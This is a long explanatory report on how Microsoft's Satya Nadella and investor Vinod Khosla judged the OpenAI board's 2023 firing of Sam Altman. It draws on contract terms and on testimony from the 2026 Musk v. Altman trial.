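# How Microsoft and OpenAI's investors judged the board's unexplained firing of Sam Altman

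## The firing, the one reason given, and what power investors had

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 its leaders added a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money needed for large AI systems. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's directors, who still controlled the whole enterprise, removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The only reason they gave publicly was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. By the night of 21 November Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

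Microsoft had by then committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and several well-known venture capital firms also held stakes, but none of them had a vote on the firing. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the directors were right to remove Altman, whether they did it competently, and whether they owed investors an explanation. Someone could think the board had good grounds for the firing but handled it badly.

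Most of the inside detail comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit that a jury in Oakland heard in April and May 2026. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who left its board in 2018, sued OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft.

### Five days in November

The board had six members, including Altman and its chair, Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reported from the trial evidence that all four signed the document ending Altman's employment on 16 November. That night they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would take over as interim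 chief executive, but they did not tell Brockman.

Microsoft learned of the firing from Murati, who called its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board spoke to Altman, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. Press reports at the time said Nadella learned one minute before the public, but either way he had no time to act. At noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired, and the announcement went online immediately.

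In that announcement, posted on its website, OpenAI (2023) said the board had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors wrote that this had hindered them in their duties and that they no longer had confidence in his leadership. They gave no example and did not say what he had misled them about. O'Brien (2023) noted in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* that OpenAI declined to answer when reporters asked what the lack of candor was about. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He quit within hours, and so did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research.

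The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent staff a memo, which appears in full in Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). He said the announcement "took us all by surprise". After several conversations with the board, he wrote, management could say "definitively" that the decision was not due to "malfeasance" or to how OpenAI handled its finances, business, safety, security or privacy. He called it a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board.

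This was probably the most useful sentence of the weekend for OpenAI's investors, since a phrase like "not consistently candid" makes an investor think of fraud or a hidden loss. But the sentence was management's version of the directors' reasons. Lightcap had not known that the board was about to act, and in the same memo he told employees that he and his colleagues shared their concerns about how it had done so.

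Talks about bringing Altman back broke down on Sunday evening. The board then replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. In another statement, which Field quotes, the board said that "Sam's behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. This was a little fuller than Friday's version but still gave no examples. The directors were willing to say more in private, at least to Murati. Early on Monday, more than two days after the public announcement, she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive.

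By then Nadella had offered Altman and his colleagues jobs at Microsoft. By Monday evening more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman, according to *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023). Murati's name came first on the letter, and Sutskever also signed. He testified in 2026 that he had feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and he called the move "a Hail Mary" (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman Day 9*, 2026).

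On Tuesday 21 November the two sides settled. Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of technology executive Bret Taylor, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep a seat. Taylor oversaw the law firm WilmerHale's investigation into the firing.

The old directors legally stayed in control to the end, because they fired Altman, rehired him and appointed their own successors. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reports that Altman confirmed this sequence in court. He had earlier said on a podcast that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure". That seems right, though it is an odd remark from the person who benefited. Within a weekend, the employees took away the board's practical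 power to fire him, which investors could not have done through their contracts.

### What the investors had signed

OpenAI (2019) announced a new subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees became limited partners, who shared in the profits without running the business. Each partner's returns were capped, at 100 times the investment for first-round investors, and anything above the caps went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Every investor signed an agreement that the OpenAI Charter, the organization's statement of its mission, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI put this in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork.

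In 2023 a new entity, OpenAI Global, LLC, took over as the vehicle for investment. Its operating agreement warned investors that they could lose their whole contribution and that it would be "wise to view any investment" in the company "in the spirit of a donation", because it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task.) The company had no obligation ever to make a profit. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, a later critique of OpenAI's restructuring plans, stresses another line in the agreement, that the duty to the mission and the Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", and treats it as legally binding on management.

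No investor who had read this warning could claim to have expected an ordinary board. But the warning covered only the risk that the directors might sacrifice investors' returns to the mission, not how much they would tell investors when they did so.

Microsoft signed on these terms three times. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the sums as undisputed facts in an order of January 2026, available as FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*:

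| Year | Microsoft's investment | Ceiling on its return |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 percent a year from January 2025 |

Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, did not find the cap very strict. She wrote to colleagues in July 2019 that it was larger than 90 percent of public companies, and that the real money would come from selling computing power to OpenAI. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, got exclusive licenses to commercialize its technology, and could place 20 of its own employees inside OpenAI. But if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose access to later models. The board could therefore damage Microsoft's investment far more by declaring AGI than by replacing the chief executive, and Microsoft had no seat on the board.

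Microsoft did have a right of approval over "Major Decisions". An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court filings, lists these as changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Each needed the consent of a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much money they had contributed. Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85 percent of the total, which implies that the others had together put in less than $180 million. Microsoft could therefore block any of these decisions by refusing its consent.

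This veto did not cover the firing because it applied inside the partnership. Limited partners could block certain things that OpenAI wanted to do with the business they had invested in, but the nonprofit's directors chose the chief executive. The limited partners neither elected those directors nor sat on the board, and nothing in the memo's list concerns who runs the company. Piedmont Exedra describes the right a little differently, as a say in major decisions that affected the commercialization of OpenAI's technology, and a lawyer might have tried to stretch that wording to cover the loss of Altman. But Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, described the company's position in his deposition as "zero voting rights."

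The veto mattered in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Wetter testified that this did count as a Major Decision. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the new company after the conversion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

In December 2023, as competition regulators looked at the partnership, a Microsoft spokesperson said that the company "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and had only a right to a share of profits (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft had an obvious interest in downplaying its influence at the time. It had held a lot of practical leverage in November, though not through voting rights, because OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centers. Nadella and his colleagues even texted Altman their opinions of candidates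 for the new board while he was negotiating his return.

The venture firms had less power and less information. Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital held no board seats. According to Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired*, they had bought their shares through tender offers, in which investors buy from employees at a set price, though Khosla Ventures had also invested directly in 2019. Mathews reviewed investment materials from earlier in 2023 and found nothing like a "key man" clause, which gives investors certain rights if a named leader departs. One investor told her that nobody had kept them informed. OpenAI's investors also could not vote the directors out, as shareholders in an ordinary company could.

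### The reasons that came out later

Toner gave her first long public account of the firing in May 2024 and accused Altman of repeated dishonesty, Fortune (2024) reported. She testified at the 2026 trial that there had been "no one single cause". The directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to their oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

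The best-documented example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner and McCauley testified that they had no advance notice and learned of it from screenshots on social media, which McCauley found "extremely concerning". Altman replied that the product was a "research preview" built on existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He conceded that he probably never emailed the directors about this release. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much they matter.

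Sutskever went further in a report on Altman that other directors had asked him to write. The report, 52 pages long by Field's account, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever also wrote that Altman had created an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley spoke of "real doubts" about whether the board could trust what Altman told it, and of a "toxic culture" in which others copied him. She also described growing doubts that the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing its profit-making arm.

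Much of Sutskever's material reportedly came from Murati, whose testimony contains the most specific charge. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Altman's claim was incorrect, and when a lawyer asked Murati whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026). Field lists OpenAI's safety processes among the subjects of Altman's alleged lies and omissions, along with his ownership stake in OpenAI's startup fund. If the directors had those matters in mind in 2023, Lightcap's assurance that nothing financial or safety-related was behind the decision was too sweeping. Murati's description of her own complaints as "completely management related" is closer to his memo.

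Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman was "creating chaos" and at times deceived her, but that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. She also testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification because OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Toner, by contrast, called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" after the firing, and said that Murati had shown no interest in telling her staff how much her own conversations with the directors had contributed to it.

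Murati stands by her criticisms, and Sutskever said he changed sides because of the danger to the company, so neither reversal was a retraction. Their reversals are strong evidence that the board handled the removal badly, but much weaker evidence about whether it had grounds.

Altman disputes the central charge. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, attributing the conflict to "misunderstandings" and criticizing how the directors had removed him, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. The jury decided against Musk, a verdict Microsoft welcomed, DW reported. But Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's promises to its donors and Microsoft's alleged part in breaking them, so the jurors did not have to decide whether Altman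 had lied to his board.

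## What Satya Nadella said, in 2023 and under oath in 2026

Microsoft had invested more money in OpenAI than any other outsider when the board fired Altman in November 2023. In interviews the following Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained that no director had contacted him before the firing and that none had told him specifically why it happened. He repeated both complaints in May 2026 as a witness in Musk v. Altman, where Microsoft was one of the defendants. He has said much less about whether the board was right.

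### The interviews of 20 November 2023

By that Monday Nadella had offered Altman a job, and most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave. Jones's *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (2023) reports that Nadella told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that "surprises are bad" and that Microsoft "would definitely want some governance changes", though he did not say whether he wanted a board seat. He knew of no specific actions by Altman that had led to the firing. BGR's *Satya Nadella Doesn't Know If Sam Altman Actually Works For Microsoft* (2023) reports that he acknowledged OpenAI had not told him its reasons.

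The only explanation Nadella could offer Bloomberg was a "breakdown in communications". Jones and BGR both attribute that phrase to the board, but it closely matches the memo Brad Lightcap sent to staff that Saturday. If Nadella took it from the memo, he was repeating the view of OpenAI's management, which was also surprised by the firing.

In a CNBC interview (2023), Nadella said it was "very clear that something has to change around the governance". He was "open to both options" for Altman's team, which could work at OpenAI or at Microsoft. The interviewer, Jon Fortt, invited him to explain the rift between Altman and the board if he knew more about it, but Nadella didn't offer an explanation. When Fortt suggested that Microsoft would come out of the crisis with more leverage over OpenAI, Nadella replied, "I don't think of this as leverage."

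He made his strongest claim on the podcast On With Kara Swisher (2023). When Swisher, a journalist, asked whether the board should have consulted him, he said, "At the very least, right?" He granted that a nonprofit board has its own commitment to its mission, but he thought a partner deserved "to be consulted on big decisions", which is more than a right to advance notice. He based this on how much Microsoft had put into OpenAI, and did not say that any contract required it (none of the rights described earlier clearly did). He also promised that Microsoft would never again "get surprised like this".

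Swisher then asked about the board's allegations. "I am not aware of any of those things," Nadella said, adding that nobody had raised the allegations in his conversations "with them".

### The testimony of 11 May 2026

Nadella told the jury much the same story in blunter language. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported that he was "pretty surprised, to say the least", and thought a director should have contacted Microsoft first because it was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". His first concern, according to The American Bazaar (2026), was whether fraud, financial misconduct, a security risk or an ethical violation was behind the firing. He said he asked the directors why they had fired Altman and that they "never gave me a specific answer". "It was amateur city as far as I'm concerned," he said, as quoted in the Financial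 Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was ‘amateur city’*.

The Financial Times reported that Nadella also agreed a lack of candor would be grounds to fire a chief executive. So he accepted that the board's stated reason would have been good enough if true, and his complaint was that the directors gave him nothing to judge it by. His phrase "amateur city" criticized how they handled the firing but left open whether they had grounds for it.

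Nadella also supposed that "some jealousies or communications or what have you" had played a part in the firing (The American Bazaar, 2026). If jealousy was the board's real motive, its stated concern about candor was a pretext. But Nadella was guessing, and "or what have you" does not suggest that he had much evidence.

Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted for the firing, gave testimony the same day that supported Nadella's view of the board's competence. He said that the process "seemed rushed", that the directors "weren't so experienced in these matters" and that their legal advice "wasn't very good". Sutskever had changed sides within days in 2023, so he is not a neutral judge, but he took part in the decision and was criticizing his own conduct as well as that of the others.

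### When Microsoft heard

Accounts differ on how much warning Nadella had. Press reports in 2023 said he learned of the firing one minute before the public announcement, and Fortune (2026) says "minutes before". Kevin Scott said it was 10 to 15 minutes before the board spoke to Altman. Windows Central's *It was sort of amateur city* says Nadella learned of the ouster only "after the fact".

The last version is probably a loose reading of his testimony. The Wealth Advisor, republishing a Yahoo Finance report, says Nadella testified that he did not know of the decision in advance and that someone pulled him out of a meeting to tell him. The directors had decided by Thursday night, so he could have heard after the decision but before the announcement. Scott's version is the best evidence, because Murati also called Scott and he wrote down the timeline within two days. The difference hardly matters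 to Nadella's complaint, since fifteen minutes is too short for a consultation and the call came from Murati, who was not on the board.

### Whether he really had no explanation

Nadella asked at least one director for an explanation. The Statesman, an Indian newspaper summarizing an article in The New Yorker, reported that after recovering from the shock, he called Adam D'Angelo, the only director he knew, and pressed him for details. D'Angelo only repeated the public statement's line about candor, and Nadella hung up in frustration.

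The New Yorker's account of the call fits Nadella's testimony but may not be independent of it. The magazine had evidently heard from people at Microsoft, several of whom thought the board's decision "mind-bogglingly stupid", and they could have been repeating Nadella's own version. It is also unclear how hard he tried after that. In court he used the phrase "whenever I asked", which suggests he asked repeatedly, but in 2023 he said on Swisher's podcast that he "quite frankly didn't engage with the OpenAI board" all through the weekend.

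He did, however, get an explanation from inside Microsoft. At 7:31 a.m. on Sunday 19 November, Scott emailed Frank Shaw, the company's head of communications, with Nadella among the recipients. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) published the email's opening from the trial record, and *Why Sam Altman was fired*, an article on the trade site Indian Television, has the full text. Scott offered "our best understanding of what was going on", which centered on Sutskever.

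In Scott's account, Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds" with Altman for two reasons. First, OpenAI's researchers wanted more staff and more GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and they blamed the shortage on the part of the company that ran ChatGPT and sold access to the models. Scott called this tension natural and said he had seen it everywhere he had worked. The second reason was "deeply personal". Altman had promoted Jakub Pachocki, who used to work for Sutskever, and put him in charge of the main research on new models. Pachocki was making fast progress on a problem Sutskever had worked on for years, and Scott thought Sutskever was having "a very, very hard time with this".

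An employee with these grievances would normally have to accept the boss's decision or quit, Scott wrote, but Sutskever also sat on the board. Scott considered the other directors "highly susceptible" to his pitch because they were inexperienced and two of them had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about dangerous AI. None of them knew how to handle replacing a chief executive, he added, and they "didn't seek experience out", which is much the same criticism as the "amateur city" remark two and a half years later.

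The day after this email, Nadella told Swisher, referring to Sutskever, "I don't know anything about his opinions about what happened". This is hard to reconcile with what Scott had sent him. Nadella may not have read the email, may not have counted a colleague's theory as knowledge, or may not have wanted to discuss a famous scientist's jealousies on a podcast while he was trying to hire OpenAI's staff. But his later talk of "jealousies" closely resembles Scott's second reason, and he probably got the idea from Scott or from the same conversations.

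None of this contradicts Nadella's narrower claim that the directors gave him no explanation, since Scott was not a director and did not attribute any part of his theory to one. The theory was also one-sided. Scott took Altman's side on both disputes and never discussed whether Altman had misled the board, which was the only thing the board had alleged. Resentment of Altman would not make that allegation false. The email also contains none of the specific charges that came out later, such as Murati's account of the skipped safety review. It is therefore misleading to say that Nadella had no explanation, because he had a fairly detailed one from Altman's sympathizers, though it did not address Altman's candor.

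### Why the directors kept Microsoft out

The directors left Microsoft out on purpose, according to The Statesman. In her public account of May 2024, Toner said they told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them as soon as he suspected anything.

If that premise is right, Nadella was among the last people they could safely tell. He had worked closely with Altman for more than four years and by his own account barely knew the board. The board also had a reason of principle not to consult him. McCauley said in her deposition, which Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom, that she had understood OpenAI to be "structured to resist pressure from investors". Asking OpenAI's largest investor for its view before replacing the chief executive would have invited that pressure.

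Microsoft's next steps suggest that the directors had judged the risk correctly. The Statesman describes three plans that Microsoft executives drew up on a video call. Plan A was to support Murati and see whether the board would reverse the firing or at least explain it. Plan B was to use Microsoft's leverage to get Altman reappointed and replace some of the directors. Plan C was to hire Altman and his best colleagues and in effect rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft.

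The need for secrecy can justify the lack of warning, but that need ended at noon on Friday, when Altman learned he was fired. It does not explain why D'Angelo had nothing to add when Nadella called him afterwards.

### The job offer

Microsoft started on Plan C almost at once. At 7:42 on Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea", according to messages GeekWire found in the court filings. That evening he forwarded Altman a note from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith wrote that Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and could file the papers as soon as the state office opened on Monday. He also offered to "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman answered "kk".

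Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, mostly to match pay and shares the employees stood to lose. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) puts the offer at up to $29 billion. Microsoft never had to spend the money, because Altman went back to OpenAI.

In his deposition, Nadella called the move "definitely not my preferred thing". He said the worst outcome would have been for the staff to leave and "go to our competition". He told the jury that he had wanted to "hang on to the band" and to help OpenAI's board "get control of their own employees".

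That last claim is hard to accept. A standing offer of jobs made it much easier for the employees to defy the board. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She said it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Nadella may well have meant only to keep the team away from Google and other rivals, but the offer had the same effect on the directors whatever his intent.

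Atkins reported that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. In 2023, Nadella said he had told OpenAI that Microsoft would be "happy for Sam to come back if that's what you choose". But Microsoft had a subsidiary ready and jobs open to everyone at OpenAI, so he had little need to demand anything.

### What Microsoft stood to lose

Nadella agreed in court that dishonesty toward a board is a firing offense. Yet he offered Altman a senior job within two days of the board's accusation, without waiting to find out whether it was true. In his defense, he had worked with Altman for years, Lightcap had ruled out malfeasance in his memo, and the directors had given Nadella no specifics to support their accusation.

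He had strong reasons not to. In January 2023 Smith sent Microsoft's board a memo with a target return of $92 billion, the sum of the three ceilings in the table above, on the company's $13 billion investment. When Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, brought this up, Nadella replied that the return could just as easily have been zero, GeekWire reported. That is a fair point about the risk Microsoft took, but it is also a good reason to want OpenAI back to normal as fast as possible, whatever Altman had or had not told his directors.

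Microsoft also depended on OpenAI's technology. Before the $10 billion investment, Nadella wrote to Amy Hood that "all the IP is with OpenAI" and that it made no sense to spend so much without "control of destiny". But in November 2023 he told Swisher that Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the rights to carry on even if OpenAI "disappeared tomorrow". In court he said he had been trying to reassure customers. His claim had some basis, because the 2023 deal had widened Microsoft's rights. But Microsoft would not have been ready to pay $25 billion for OpenAI's staff if it had needed nothing more from OpenAI.

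Nadella's interest in the outcome is a reason to give less weight to his opinion of Altman and his guess about jealousy. It matters less for his complaint about the board's silence, since even Murati, who supplied much of the directors' material, had wanted more explanation from them.

### Choosing the new directors

On Tuesday 21 November, while Altman was negotiating his return, he texted Microsoft's executives to ask what they thought of possible directors. The names were redacted in the court papers until the trial revealed them. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. He had suggested Bing Gordon, a video game executive and venture capitalist, but dropped the suggestion when Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon, where he had spent 14 years on the board. Nadella acknowledged on the stand that he had objected to both candidates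 because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI, GeekWire reported.

Nadella's stated reason was that Microsoft competed with those companies, even though he was giving his view on who should govern a charity. A rival's former executive might also be a poor choice for OpenAI, since a director sees its plans.

Nadella answered that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. When a lawyer asked what Microsoft could have done in that case, he said "None", according to The American Bazaar, which also reported that Microsoft had suggested 13 or 14 people and that OpenAI initially picked none of them. Smith thought Larry Summers "so mercurial" as to be too risky, but Summers joined anyway. However, Altman asked the Microsoft executives "can you guys live with it?" before he settled, and neither Greene nor Gordon got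 a seat. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had proposed, joined the board in March 2024. GeekWire called this influence a "shadow veto". That seems a little strong given Summers's appointment, but Microsoft clearly had far more say over the new board than it had over the firing. Microsoft also got a non-voting observer's seat.

Molo's side asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in AI safety. Nadella said he "didn't think the challenge was safety" and that the board needed enough maturity to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his evidence, because if the directors never told him why they had fired Altman, he could not know that safety had nothing to do with it.

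### The lawsuit and the verdict

Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust, meaning that it helped OpenAI's leaders betray the purpose for which he and others had given money. Anything that suggested Microsoft controlled the nonprofit's board helped his case, so Nadella had a legal reason to testify that he had little influence in 2023. His testimony on that point deserves more caution than his complaint that nobody told him anything, which he had made in public before Musk sued in 2024.

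The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours. They found that Musk had filed his suit after the legal time limit, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Microsoft therefore won without a finding on whether its part in Altman's return had been proper.

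## Vinod Khosla and the venture investors

Nadella criticized how the directors fired Altman but said little about their motives. Vinod Khosla, the first venture capitalist to invest in OpenAI, was less cautious. Within three days of the firing, he published an op-ed questioning the directors' qualifications and blaming their philosophy.

Khosla co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and now runs Khosla Ventures. He put $50 million into OpenAI at a valuation of $1 billion, twice as much as any first investment he had made in 40 years, according to *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He apologized to his firm's backers, saying he realized "how foolhardy this looks". Bergman, in *OpenAI backer Vinod Khosla on why all the executive departures may be*, dates the investment to 2018, but OpenAI did not announce its capped-profit company until 2019. If the totals in OpenAI's June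 2019 memo include his money, Khosla had supplied more than a quarter of the money that did not come from Microsoft, yet he had only about 4 percent of the limited partners' vote. If the 100-times cap for first-round investors applied to him, he could earn up to $5 billion.

### A verdict within 24 hours

Khosla said on *Artificial* (2024), The Wall Street Journal's podcast series about OpenAI, that he heard about the firing from a caller who asked him what was going on. He told Altman that the decision was "ridiculous" and promised to support him whatever happened. After they talked, he was "very convinced very quickly, within the first 24 hours" that this was "a kooky board that was doing kooky things". In public he called Altman "a once-in-a-generation CEO". NDTV's *Want Him Back At OpenAI, But* quotes his post saying that his firm wanted Altman back at OpenAI "but will back him in whatever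 he does next".

Khosla seems to have relied mainly on Altman himself in judging whether Altman had been candid. He left a little room for doubt, telling The Wall Street Journal that he didn't believe the directors could fire Altman "without really having some facts that I didn't know about then". He probably meant that the firing would stand only if they had such facts. He couldn't rule out that they did, but he made up his mind without waiting to find out.

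### The op-ed

Khosla's op-ed, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in The Information, a technology news site, on Monday 20 November. He argued that the wrong boards can damage companies, and that the weekend's events had shown this. He said a fancy title can give people "a false sense of understanding" of how entrepreneurs innovate, and gave Toner's title at Georgetown as an example. In his view, the directors had misapplied their "religion" of effective altruism, a movement Kevin Scott also mentioned in his email to Microsoft colleagues. Khosla thought this could have delayed the benefits of AI, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child.

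The general claim about boards is hard to dispute, and by that Monday OpenAI was in danger of losing most of its staff. But other people's reactions to the firing caused part of the damage. *‘I’ve never seen anything like this’* (2023), a Financial Times account republished by The Irish Times, reports that Khosla and other investors added to the threat of mass departures by saying publicly that they would fund any new Altman company.

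Khosla also judged the board by the harm to the company, but the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission. Someone working to reinstate Altman used the same standard in Unique Tokens' *OpenAI staff and investors swing behind Altman returning as CEO*, another republished Financial Times report. This person said that in "a real company" a board's first rule is "do no harm". OpenAI had warned its investors that it was not that sort of company. Still, it is hard to see how a sudden collapse would have served the mission, so the objection has some force even by the directors' own standard.

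The point about titles applies only to Toner. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI, D'Angelo had co-founded Quora after working as an executive at Facebook, and McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sutskever also did much to start the process by bringing the other directors a list of about 20 incidents in which Altman had misled executives. The directors lacked experience in replacing a chief executive, as Sutskever later testified, but many successful entrepreneurs have never done that either.

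Khosla also argued that founders should run companies, because "the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones". This may be a sensible rule for a venture investor, who can lose only the stake in each company and can cover the losses on many bad founders with the gains from one great one. But a board oversees a single company and has to judge the chief executive it has. Khosla granted that "abuse happens" but gave the directors no way to tell when it had. Sutskever, one of the directors who fired Altman, was also a founder, so a preference for founders didn't settle which side to take.

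### Was it about effective altruism?

The directors had published no detailed reasons when Khosla wrote, so he was guessing at their motive from their backgrounds. Another investor was also guessing when he or she told the Financial Times that weekend, "They had an argument about moving too fast. That's it." The newspaper described Toner and McCauley, two of the board's six members, as adherents of effective altruism, but it did not describe D'Angelo or Sutskever that way.

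Emmett Shear, the board's new interim chief executive, contradicted the theory either before the op-ed came out or within hours of it. Shear (2023) said in a statement posted at about 1 a.m. that Monday that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job. He wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models.

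Shear had heard from the directors, so his statement is better evidence than Khosla's inference. But he had been in charge for only a few hours and badly needed to calm the staff. He also didn't give the real reason, and the word "specific" doesn't rule out a more general worry about safety. Bret Taylor, the new board's chairman, later gave a similar account in reply to Toner. According to Mind.ua's *‘He pissed everyone off’*, he said after an outside review that the firing was unrelated to the pace of development, among other things. The old board had picked Shear and Taylor led its replacement, so they had different loyalties, though both had reason to reassure customers.

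Later evidence shows that honesty and safety were harder to separate than either man suggested. Murati testified that Altman misinformed her about whether a model could skip a safety review. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

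If these accounts are right, the directors cared about safety procedures and could not trust Altman to tell them whether OpenAI was following those procedures. A director could share all of Khosla's optimism about AI and still object to that. The same summary says the directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which meant that OpenAI's investors would not share in its profits. Altman said he did not benefit from it. Khosla might have been expected to share at least the directors' concern about the fund.

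So if the directors fired Altman out of distrust, the op-ed's argument about effective altruism is mostly wrong, but its complaint that they handled the firing badly is still valid. Shear, whom they had just appointed, agreed that the process and communications around the removal had been "handled very badly" and promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days.

### The cost of delay

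Khosla's warning about doctors and tutors holds only if firing Altman would have slowed AI down. It might have done so for some months, but Altman was already planning a new company, which Khosla had offered to back, and Microsoft soon offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. The same people would probably have kept building similar models elsewhere, so OpenAI's investors would have borne much more of the lasting loss than future patients and students.

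He also assumed that slowing down would bring almost no benefit, because he considered the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "minuscule". In the longer extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI*, he put "sentient AI destroying the world" in the same class as an asteroid strike. He compared AI to the steam engine, which multiplied muscle power much as AI would multiply expertise. The analogy is reasonable for the benefits but poor for the danger, because people who fear AI mostly worry that it will plan and act on its own, which a steam engine can't do. Even a very small chance of losing everything could outweigh a few months' delay, so Khosla needed to give at least a rough probability, and he didn't. His list of "large and looming risks" also included cyberwar and AI that manipulates voters, which a cautious AI board might well worry about too.

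### Khosla since 2023

Khosla has kept backing Altman. Bergman reported that Khosla's firm invested again in October 2024, in a $6.6 billion round that valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and that Sequoia did not take part. Murati and Sutskever had left by then. Khosla, who called both Altman and himself "a big fan of speed," thought that many of those leaving wanted to start something of their own, and that OpenAI was also reorganizing to move faster.

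In March 2026 Khosla told Fortune that Elon Musk had wanted to run OpenAI "like a private fiefdom", Lichtenberg reported. That is an odd complaint from someone who thinks founders should lead, since Musk was also a founder. But Khosla added that he "wasn't privy" to those early fights and that listeners should take his view "with a grain of salt". The op-ed would have been better with the same caution. None of these later remarks addresses what the directors have said about Altman's honesty.

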